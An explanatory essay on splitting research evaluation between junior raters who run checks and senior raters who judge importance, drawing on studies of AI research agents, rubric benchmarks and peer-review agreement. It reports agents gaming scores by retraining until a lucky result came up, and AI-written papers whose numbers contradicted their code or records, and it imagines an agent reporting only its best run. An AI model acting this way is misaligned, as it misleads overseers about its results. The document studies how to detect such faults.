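# Dividing the evaluation of research between junior and senior raters

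## Why split the evaluation of research at all?

Evaluating research means deciding whether its results are correct, new and important. Journals and conferences give this work to peer reviewers, who each read a whole paper and recommend that the editors accept or reject it. One alternative is to divide these questions between junior and senior raters. Junior raters, such as students, have training in research methods but little research record. They would check the code, statistics and citations, and whether the results can be reproduced. Senior raters, who are experienced researchers in the field, would judge the work's importance, its novelty and the research taste behind it, meaning the sense of which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Some raters would be assisted raters, who work with an AI system that searches the literature, runs code or proposes criticisms.

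Interest in such a split has grown because AI systems now do research. Research agents, which are language models connected to tools and run in a loop, propose ideas, write code, run experiments and draft papers. People need to score this output to know which of it to trust. They also need scores for training, because developers improve an AI system by adjusting it to increase a number called the reward, and a research score can serve as the reward. Carlsmith gives this as a core reason why evaluation matters to automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith adds that even without direct training, developers who can tell good work from bad can improve their systems by trial and error.

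### Research with a score and research without one

Some research comes with a score built in. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a set of agents that Anthropic's fellowship programme had put to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them at a time worked on a single failure, such as deception, or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small language model for about thirty minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. For every safety benchmark, a standard test of the failure in question, the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

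closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any term is zero, so a method can't score well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

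Nobody has to read a method to rank it this way, and the agents produced 1,601 of them. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of technical safety work behind them. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Even if the researchers had won, machine scoring would still let the search continue without a reader.

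Even here, a person can notice a problem that the number doesn't show. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the test for general abilities because it was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research. Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

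An earlier Anthropic project shows the same limit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues picked a problem they call "outcome-gradable": how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But one of the agents' leading methods gave no significant improvement when the team tried it on a production model. In its summary of this work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat, and suggests that the field's bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

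Without a score, somebody has to read the research to evaluate it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two agents that each wrote a paper on an open-ended question. Both papers were bad enough to reject, and AI reviewers rejected them. These two rejections don't show that the reviewers can recognise quality, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both papers.

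*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), uses the words "crisp" and "fuzzy" for this difference. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Reasonable experts may disagree on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, because the criteria are unclear. Human judgment is also systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, which is a harder problem than disagreement. Carlsmith sorts whole domains along similar lines. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and experiments or formal proofs eventually provide a check on their answers. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting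 the distant future, evaluators can do little except think and argue.

Most papers contain both crisp questions and fuzzy ones, and the proposal to split evaluation depends on this mix.

### The probe paper

To illustrate the division, suppose that an AI agent has written a paper on detecting deception in language models. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from those numbers. According to the paper, a probe can tell a model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. Table 2 lists the probe's accuracy as 92% on 500 test answers, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the text. A significance test gives a probability below 0.001 of a difference this large if the two were equally accurate. The agent has supplied its code, and the paper cites forty earlier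 works.

Much of this can be checked. A check is a narrow question that a stated procedure can answer. Does the code run, and does it reproduce Table 2? Is the significance test the right one for two classifiers that judged the same 500 answers? Do the forty cited works exist, and do they contain what the paper attributes to them? Did any of the test answers also appear in the training data? A capable student who has never worked on deception could start on all of these.

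Other questions have no agreed procedure, such as whether the probe is a real advance or a routine variation on older ones. If the agent obtained its deceptive answers by instructing a model to lie, those answers may have little in common with the deception that safety researchers worry about. Bowkis and colleagues count such probes among "alignment proxies", measurements that stand in for a property nobody can observe directly. They treat inferring the property from the proxy as a difficult fuzzy judgment. The split assigns that judgment to a senior rater.

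Any rater's answers can be judged on reliability, which is whether different raters give the same answer, and on validity, which is whether the answer is right. Suppose two students rerun the code, both get 92%, and correctly conclude that the code reproduces the table. If a fifth of the test answers had leaked into the training data, they might also agree that the probe is 92% accurate on new material, and both would be wrong. Reliability is much easier to measure than validity, even with a correction for chance agreement, so evidence about raters tends to be evidence about reliability.

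### Why senior time is scarce

There is now more research than the people who check it can keep up with. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers ahead of peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which attributes part of the rise to AI tools. The server relies on volunteer moderators, and on 1 October it limited how much each author may submit, as a stopgap. It still received 42,000 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

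Editors used to cope with volume partly by skimming. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, points to a reason this is getting harder: generative AI may be weakening the link between a paper's visible features and its scientific quality. Clumsy writing used to be a fair warning of poor research, but the probe paper would read fluently whether or not the probe worked.

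*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives the most direct account of the shortage of time to review research. The two researchers gave groups of commercially available AI agents a topic or a field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two could read in a week, and after a few weeks they had produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of experiments. Reviewing these 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take one person more than seven months, assuming three working days each, which Gusev and Bernal Neira think is, if anything, too short. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI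 spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### The case for the split

Their backlog gives a rough idea of how much senior time a split could save. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the three days on each item go to checks and one to judgment. A senior researcher would then need 159 days to do everything, but only 53 to do the judging alone. If a third of the items fail their checks and go back to the agents before a senior rater opens them, the judging takes about 35 days. In general, for N items that each take c days to check and j days to judge, with a share f failing the checks, senior time falls from N(c + j) to N(1 − f)j.

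The other 106 days of work move to people whom a field has in larger numbers, or to machines. There is precedent for finding such people quickly. Verma reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, had nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000. Verma also notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors already do much of the world's peer review and are overburdened. Their time is limited, but the present system already uses some of it to ask second-year students whether a result is important, which is probably the question they are least equipped to answer.

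A second argument for the split is that it would get work done that hardly anyone does now. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that most published computational results are never rerun, because a rerun takes a person days or weeks. Today, a senior reviewer of the probe paper would most likely read Table 2 and believe it, so having a student run the code is an improvement, no matter what the student misses.

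Two papers on automated research also draw a similar division. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, finds mechanical grading most credible in the coding and execution stages, where a program either runs or does not. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study from chip-design software, argues that executable tests can establish certain technical properties but not whether a problem is useful or a comparison is informative.

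Splitting the evaluation would also help with training, because a reward needs far more scored examples than senior researchers could supply. A developer also learns little from a single verdict of "reject", while separate scores would show whether the probe paper failed because its code was broken or because its question was dull.

A rival proposal divides the papers instead of the questions. In Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson suggest that AI review simpler studies, such as cross-sectional surveys, and that people re-examine a random sample of them. Human experts would review experiments and other complex designs. This is easier to administer, but it would send the whole probe paper to an expert, including its forty citations, and leave most surveys with no human opinion on whether they were worth doing.

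Gusev and Bernal Neira object more fundamentally to using people as checkers at all. They doubt that many researchers want a career of inspecting machine output, and they expect hurried reviewers to approve work they have not read, since "a signature looks the same as a review". Agents had also found every known error in their own corpus before any person looked. This suggests that the junior tier may come to consist largely of assisted raters who audit a sample of machine-made checks, though the distinction between checks and judgments would remain. The finding does not show that agents check better than students do, because Gusev and Bernal Neira did not have people review the same material independently.

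Carlsmith doubts how far decomposition, the practice of breaking an evaluation into smaller tasks for different people or AI systems, can work. He argues that a giant team of average workers from an online job marketplace would be badly placed to evaluate new work in string theory, however finely someone divided the task. The extreme form of this objection doesn't apply to the split between junior and senior raters, because the junior raters have research training and the senior raters are experts. The milder form still applies, because some checks that look narrow may require broader knowledge. For example, to notice that the probe paper's text-only classifier is a weak baseline, a rater has to know what a strong one looks like.

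### Judging the output and judging the process

All of this concerns the paper itself, but Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by that alone. Output-focused evaluation examines the thing produced, while process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. A reader assessing a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or can ask about the authors' reputation and how the book was reviewed. Carlsmith's example of mixing the two is a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same details would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could invent one easily.

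Reviewers of human research get a good deal of process evidence without asking for it. They can usually assume that a colleague was trying to find something out and would be embarrassed by a fabricated table. That assumption needs separate support when the researcher is an AI agent, and Chen and colleagues used several checks to provide it. Each agent had to write up its method before it saw any results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the write-up. After each run, a third monitor searched the full record of the agent's work for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

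Such conduct can be invisible in the finished work. If the agent that wrote the probe paper had trained two hundred probes and reported only the best, its code might still run, Table 2 might still reproduce and all forty citations might be sound. A junior rater could still catch this by comparing the number of runs in the logs with the number in the paper, so this part of process evaluation is an ordinary check. The agent's record on work that people can check justifies trust in work they can't check only if its good behaviour generalises from one to the other. Carlsmith expects the question of how behaviour generalises to matter more as direct evaluation of the output gets weaker.

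## Which parts of an evaluation can be turned into checks?

Senior raters can hand a question about a paper to junior raters only if answering it does not require experience that junior raters lack. Four tests help identify such questions.

1. The answer does not depend on the rater's views. Two people who disagree about which research is worthwhile should still give the same answer.
2. The evidence lies in a known place, such as the code, a table or a cited work, so the rater knows when to stop looking.
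3. A procedure leads from the evidence to the answer, and somebody could write it down before opening the paper.
4. Raters who disagree can settle the dispute by going back to the evidence or repeating the procedure, without deferring to whoever is more senior.

### Applying the tests

One question that passes all four tests is whether the probe paper's code reproduces its two accuracies, 92% for the probe and 84% for the text-only classifier. The rater installs the code on a clean machine, runs it and compares the output with Table 2. But training involves randomness, so a rerun might give 91.3% instead of 92%, and two raters without an agreed tolerance could disagree about whether that matches. Someone with some knowledge of how much such results usually vary has to set the tolerance beforehand, but a rater can apply it without that knowledge.

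A rater can easily check whether code runs. Checking whether it implements the method in the paper takes longer, because the rater has to understand both, but any dispute will be about particular lines. Whether the code is free of errors can't be turned into a check, because although finding a bug settles the question, no procedure can confirm that there are none.

A rater can recompute a significance test from the stored predictions and use a textbook to check whether the test suits two classifiers that judged the same answers. Deciding whether 500 answers of this kind can support a claim about deception in general takes judgment. The rater can mostly check whether the forty citations are sound with a library search and some reading. It is harder to check whether the paper left out a work it should have cited, because the evidence could be anywhere in the literature.

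Novelty has the same difficulty. A rater can refute a claim to be first by finding an earlier paper, but can't confirm it by failing to find one. Even when there is an earlier paper, researchers may disagree about how much the new probe adds. Importance does worst on the tests. People's answers depend on what they think the field needs, and much of the evidence won't exist until years later, when other researchers have used the result or ignored it.

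In the position paper *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues similarly classed ten criteria from thirteen sets of peer review guidelines by their ground truth, meaning a reliable answer to compare with the reviewer's. They call the ground truth "relatively reliable" only for completeness of reporting. They call it "limited" for technical soundness, adequacy of methods, literature coverage, reproducibility and ethics, and "unavailable" when the decision is due for novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the journal or conference.

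This looks more pessimistic than the results of the four tests, which many questions about code, statistics and citations pass. The main reason is that Wang and colleagues classify whole criteria, whereas a check is a single question, and most criteria contain some questions that can be turned into checks and some that can't. The last two columns below give examples for the probe paper.

| Criterion | Ground truth at review (Wang and colleagues) | Could be a check | Remains a judgment |
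|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting completeness | Relatively reliable | Does the paper state how many answers it tested? | Which further details does a reader need? |
| Technical soundness | Limited | Does the significance test suit paired data? | Do the experiments support the conclusion? |
| Reproducibility | Limited | Does the code give 92%, within one point? | How large a deviation matters? |
| Literature coverage | Limited | Do the forty works exist? | Is an important work missing? |
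| Clarity | Unavailable | Do the figures have labelled axes? | Can the intended reader follow the argument? |
| Novelty | Unavailable | Does a named earlier paper describe the same probe? | Is the difference more than routine? |
| Significance | Unavailable | Hardly anything | Will safety researchers need this probe? |

Timing also explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues rate reproducibility as limited partly because authors promise code and data that are later incomplete or missing. A laboratory that runs its own AI agents can require them to submit code, data and logs with the paper, so raters know where to find the evidence.

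Wang and colleagues also list why reviewers differ on each criterion. On completeness of reporting, reviewers differ only in effort. On technical soundness, they also differ in expertise, familiarity with the topic and means to verify the work. On novelty and significance, they differ in all of these and in their preferences and ideas about which research deserves pursuing. The list is an illustration based on earlier literature, not a measurement, but it helps in planning how to divide the work between raters. More time and a better computer can reduce differences in effort and means, but not in preference.

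### How PaperBench turns a paper into checks

The most thorough attempt to break research down into checks is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents could replicate machine learning research. It used 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading conference in the field. Without seeing the original authors' code, an agent had to write code that reproduced a paper's experiments and a script that ran everything. The team then copied the agent's files to a fresh machine and ran the script there, so that they could distinguish computed results from numbers the agent had simply typed in.

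The team then graded each attempt with a rubric, a written set of weighted criteria, which PaperBench arranges as a tree. The root is the broadest outcome, that the attempt has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The separate contributions are below it, followed by more specific outcomes, such as training a certain model with the settings from the paper's appendix. The rubric writers kept splitting outcomes until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could grade each one in less than 15 minutes. They also made sure that meeting all the outcomes under a branch meant meeting the branch itself, so graders only had to grade the outcomes at the ends of the tree, called leaves. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in all, from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 for the most complicated.

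Each leaf is a yes-or-no requirement of one of three types:

- Code Development: the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something. The grader reads the code but not the output.
- Execution: a particular step actually ran. The grader reads the code and the log of the run.
- Result Match: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper. The grader reads the log and the output files, without the source code.

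In principle the Result Match leaves would be enough, since an attempt that matches every result has replicated the paper. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give credit for partial progress. They count 3,674 leaves for code, 4,076 for execution and only 566 for results. They also tried grading the code leaves alone, which is much cheaper, but those scores correlated only weakly with the full ones (0.48 for one of the agents), so grading code without running it is a poor substitute for the full evaluation.

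A leaf scores 1 or 0. The score of every other node is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score of each node beneath and w is its weight. The rubric's writers set the weights by hand, based on how much an outcome matters, not how hard it is to achieve. Working upward from the leaves gives a single percentage at the root.

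Grading one attempt took a human expert tens of hours, so the team built an AI judge from o3-mini, an OpenAI model of early 2025. The judge graded one leaf at a time, given the paper and the most relevant files. The team tested it by comparing its grades with those of human experts on attempts at five papers, treating the experts' grades as correct. They measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed with the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guessing gave 0.49. The judge scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for twelve hours of an expert's time. A model that cost $830 per paper scored 0.84.

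These models are now far out of date, but the differences between types of leaf are still informative. The judge scored 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. Comparing an output with a published number was close to mechanical, whereas deciding from the source code whether an implementation was correct led to many more disagreements. Both questions pass the four tests, so a question can be checkable and still be difficult. If an expert misread a piece of code and the judge read it correctly, the judge lost a point, so the scores can't show who was right.

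How finely to split a question depends on who will answer it. Starace and colleagues cut off the lower levels of one tree, so that the judge graded whole branches. Grading became ten times cheaper and only slightly less accurate, but results in other cases were unsatisfactory. They expect better judges to need less splitting. By the same reasoning, a first-year student may need a leaf for each step of the probe's training, while an experienced engineer could grade the training as a whole.

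### A tree for the probe paper

A tree for the probe paper could have four branches and eight leaves. In this example, a junior rater finds that the code reproduces the table but contains a simpler text-only classifier than the one the paper describes. The rater also finds that some test answers appear in the training data and that two cited works do not contain what the paper attributes to them.

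| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Weight in branch | Share of total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction (5) | The code implements both classifiers as described | 1 | 12.5% | Fail |
| | The script runs and records both accuracies | 1 | 12.5% | Pass |
| | The accuracies are 92% and 84%, within one point | 2 | 25% | Pass |
| Data (3) | No test answer appears in the training data | 2 | 20% | Fail |
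| | The files contain all 500 test answers | 1 | 10% | Pass |
| Statistics (1) | The significance test suits paired data | 1 | 10% | Pass |
| Citations (1) | All forty works exist | 1 | 5% | Pass |
| | Each work contains what the paper attributes to it | 1 | 5% | Fail |

Reproduction scores (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, data (0 + 1)/3 = 0.33, statistics 1 and citations 0.5. The paper as a whole scores

(5 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.33 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

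The overlap between test and training data lowers the paper's score by 20 points, although it casts doubt on every accuracy in Table 2. Other rules for combining answers are worth considering because a weighted average counts the overlap as one fault among several. The score also depends on the weights. If the tree's writer had given data a weight of 5 and reproduction a weight of 3, the same eight answers would have produced a score of 54%.

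This tree also has a different purpose from a PaperBench rubric. PaperBench graded attempts to replicate papers that had already passed review, and took the published results as the target. This tree is for evaluating the paper itself. Nobody could derive the leaf about overlapping data from the text of the probe paper, because the agent that wrote the paper didn't know about the problem or didn't report it. Someone who knows how such experiments go wrong has to supply that leaf.

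### Where the expertise goes

A student could grade most of this tree but could not have written it, because the writer had to think of the overlap, choose the tolerance of one point and decide how much each fault should count. Breaking an evaluation into checks therefore moves much of the need for expertise from grading to writing the checks.

PaperBench shows how much work writing checks can take. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of that paper's authors then went through it with them under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took weeks from first reading to final approval. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who agreed. They also tried to train other people to write rubrics but struggled to get the quality they wanted.

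The effort made sense for a benchmark because each rubric was used many times. The team ran 646 attempts on the 20 papers, or about 32 per rubric. A reviewer grades a new paper once. If the probe paper needed a rubric of this quality, writing it would take far more senior time than reading and judging the paper. The split saves senior time only if rubrics are quick to write or are reused.

Some rubric leaves can be reused almost unchanged. It makes sense to ask of thousands of papers whether the code runs, whether the cited works exist and whether test data appear in the training set. A laboratory can also write a rubric for a research question before its agents start work, then use it to grade every resulting paper. The remaining work is in the items that apply to only one paper.

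### What human-written rubrics offer

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, contains 101 requests of the kind people give to deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each request and the criteria for judging responses to it, a second worked through them with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. No AI system contributed. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours to produce, or roughly an hour per criterion.

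Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark what a report must do or must not do, and smaller ones mark what is merely desirable or undesirable. The negative criteria describe faults, such as a factual error, and subtract from the score if the fault is present. The final score is

score = (sum of weight × grade over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights),

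where the grade is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping essential criteria apart from optional ones makes a score of 60% easier to interpret, since a reader can see whether the missing 40% was polish or substance.

Sharma and colleagues then compared AI judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports. F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grades and fell to 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed. Some of that drop is expected, because three options leave more room to disagree than two, but it suggests that raters interpret "partly" differently. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points, but having a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail lowered it by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the extra wording changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

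The people who wrote these criteria had strong scientific backgrounds but were not specialists in each topic, so they were closer to junior raters than PaperBench's authors were. Their success is encouraging, but the requests ranged from product comparisons to historical analysis, and few required the knowledge needed to write a rubric for a new machine learning method.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter rules for a good criterion. Each criterion must state a single requirement that a rater can answer with yes or no. Its writer must not have seen any of the answers it will grade, because they may otherwise write criteria that favour the answer they prefer. Two annotators write separate rubrics for each task, and a senior reviewer merges them and removes anything subjective or ambiguous. This also divides the work between junior and senior people, with the senior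 person spending their time on editing. Under these rules, "the code implements both classifiers as described" should be split into two leaves, one for each classifier.

### Can a model write the rubric?

If language models could write the rubrics, producing them would take almost no human effort. Starace and colleagues tried this in early 2025 and found that the models available then were excellent at summarising papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with a lot of prompting.

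A year later, *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) described a system of agents that take published machine learning methods and try to improve on their results. One agent builds a tree of pass-or-fail requirements from each paper and its official code, with no human writers. The root starts with a fixed total weight, which the model divides among the branches as it splits them. Splitting stops when a node's share falls below a threshold or the tree reaches its maximum depth, so the parts to which the model gives the most weight tend to be the most detailed. The model receives the abstract and introduction when it plans the top of the tree, the methods and results further down, and the code only for the lowest levels.

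Li and colleagues do not compare these trees with human-written ones in their account of the method, and so far their system mainly uses the requirements about results. A rubric built from a paper and its code also treats both as correct, and better models alone would not remove this limit. For the probe paper, the rubric would require 92% accuracy, so a replication that removed the overlapping data and got 85% would fail.

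Models have done badly at writing rubrics on their own in studies that compared their rubrics with human ones. Zhang and colleagues had AI judges pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs, once using a rubric the judge had written and once using a human's. The judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics. The tasks were mostly general chat, coding and science questions, chosen because the worse answer often looked better, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary material and is only weak evidence about research papers. *RubricRAG* (2026) is more relevant to research papers because its test material includes the criteria from Sharma and colleagues. Without examples, off-the-shelf models reproduced human rubrics poorly. Showing them rubrics for similar tasks helped, and training them on human rubrics helped most.

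More recent work suggests that the gap narrows when an expert guides the model. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of financial research, scores from generated rubrics closely tracked those from expert rubrics. Other generators in the same study named most of the expert's criteria but left out the values. This omission is serious for a junior rater, who can check "reports revenue growth of 12%" just by reading but would need to know the right figure to check "reports the company's revenue growth."

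A common compromise now is for a model to draft the criteria and a person to correct them. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI-written papers, GPT-5.4 drafted 10 to 15 criteria for each section of a paper and the researchers revised them. Sharma and colleagues had avoided this method because they feared anchoring, a reviewer's tendency to accept what is already on the page.

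*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of the compromise, and it used research that nobody had done before. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and described what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers for 15 such projects into instructions for the agents and rubrics in PaperBench's format. The scientists then reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits, about seven per project.

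Some of these edits show what the model could not supply. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires improvement on at least four, and defines a substantial improvement as reaching the older methods' accuracy with at most half the measurements. In a materials science project, the draft required a particular software setting, and the scientist replaced it with the physical condition the setting was meant to ensure. A junior rater using the original item might have failed a sound method that met the condition in another way.

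Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each project, and an AI judge graded all 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed a separate rubric on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match its own code (90 papers) or the reported numbers contradicted the records (85). Faults of this kind pass all four tests, and someone reading only the paper would have missed many of them.

To see whether the rubrics captured what experts care about, Lee and colleagues had scientists read three of the AI-written papers on their project and comment on them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had met its goal. However, no paper met all its conditions, so a judge that was too harsh would also have done well on this measure. The rubrics covered 97% of the comments on major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with 80% of those covered. For comments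 on scientific quality and impact, coverage was 89% and agreement was 69%. The scientists had also edited the rubrics beforehand, which may have influenced what they looked for.

One disagreement between the judge and the scientist shows a limit of the checks. Two rubric items covered whether earlier literature motivated the method and how substantially the paper engaged with that literature. The judge gave high marks because the paper compared its method with several named predecessors. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they summarised earlier work without explaining why the new method took the form it did. Lee and colleagues don't try to capture this in a rubric, and leave judgments of scientific merit to experts.

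## Do raters agree more about correctness than about importance?

The case for the split assumes that competent people agree more about whether research is correct than about whether it matters. If they don't, a paper's correctness rating will depend on which junior rater gets it. Peer review provides a test, because many funders, journals and conferences ask reviewers to score correctness and importance separately.

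### Scores for whole papers

The philosopher Carole Lee collected some of the older figures in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). They are single-rater reliabilities, which compare how much scores differ between papers with how much they differ between reviewers of the same paper:

reliability = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance between reviewers of the same paper)

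The value is 1 if a paper's reviewers all give it the same score, and 0 if two reviewers of the same paper agree no more than reviewers of two different papers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reports newer figures of this kind for ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

| Where | Score for method or soundness | Score for importance or originality |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council (grants) | Methodology: 0.15 | Originality: 0.17 |
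| A psychology journal | Design: 0.19 | Importance: 0.28 |
| Another psychology journal | Design: 0.23 | Significance: 0.12 |
| ICLR 2024 | Soundness: 0.160 | Contribution: 0.193 |
| ICLR 2025 | Soundness: 0.166 | Contribution: 0.186 |

Reviewers agreed more about method than about importance in only one of the five comparisons, and agreement on both was low in all five. If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers' ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.16, averaging three reviewers' ratings gives a reliability of 0.36, and reaching 0.8 would take 21 reviewers.

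Reviewers don't agree much on anything else either. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 reliability figures from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average was 0.34, and even that may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. Their model predicts a reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement. Reliability did not differ significantly between fields, although one might expect physicists to agree more about correctness than sociologists do.

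Raters may agree somewhat more when they know the topic well. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' overall scores was 0.24 when they rated their confidence 2 out of 5, and 0.49 when they rated it 5, according to figures quoted in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). Disagreement can change decisions because many papers are close to the borderline. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as if the conference accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a rating by one level.

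### Soundness and Excitement at ACL 2023

In 2023 the organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, replaced the reviewer's overall recommendation with separate scores for Soundness and Excitement. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) explains that they hoped Soundness, with its more specific and objective criteria, would be less noisy than a single overall score. Authors could also argue about soundness in their replies, but they could not argue a reviewer into being excited.

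Rogers and colleagues then measured agreement among the three reviewers of each of 3,847 papers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, alpha treats scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. They also split the scores into positive and negative, with a cut-off of 3 for Soundness and 3.5 for Excitement.

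| Papers | Scores | Soundness: raw agreement | Excitement: raw agreement | Soundness: alpha | Excitement: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full scale | 19.1% | 23.2% | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| All | Positive or negative | 53.8% | 43.7% | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Accepted | Positive or negative | 77.3% | 37.1% | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| Rejected | Positive or negative | 37.4% | 49.6% | 0.092 | 0.074 |

On the full scale, the two alphas are nearly the same. They are also close to the alphas from two related conferences that used a single overall score, 0.318 at EMNLP 2022 and 0.348 at EACL 2023. Asking about soundness separately did not make reviewers noticeably more consistent.

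Whether raw agreement is higher for Excitement or Soundness depends on how one counts. On the full scale it is higher for Excitement, but the two are hard to compare because reviewers had nine possible Excitement scores and only five for Soundness. Rogers and colleagues rounded the half points to make the scales match. When scores are counted only as positive or negative, agreement is higher for Soundness, and much higher among accepted papers. Rogers and colleagues take this last result as a sign that it helps to ask more specific questions with more objective criteria.

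A less encouraging explanation is that much of the agreement on accepted papers comes from how the chairs chose them. The chairs rarely accepted a paper whose reviewers doubted its soundness, and 88% of main conference papers had three positive Soundness scores. Among rejected papers, reviewers agreed more often about Excitement than about Soundness. The alpha of 0.032 for Soundness among accepted papers is also too small to distinguish from zero.

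Even that low alpha is hard to interpret, because reliability falls when papers are similar in quality. Suppose the variance between papers is 1 and the variance between reviewers is 2, so that reliability is 1/3. If the variance between accepted papers is only 0.2, reliability among them is 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) make this point about grant review in *When zero may not be zero*, after another study had found a reliability of zero among top-quality proposals. They use the full range of applications to two American funding programmes to show that reliability estimates from proposals of similar quality will often be zero. A laboratory that measures agreement only on its agents' best papers should therefore expect low reliability.

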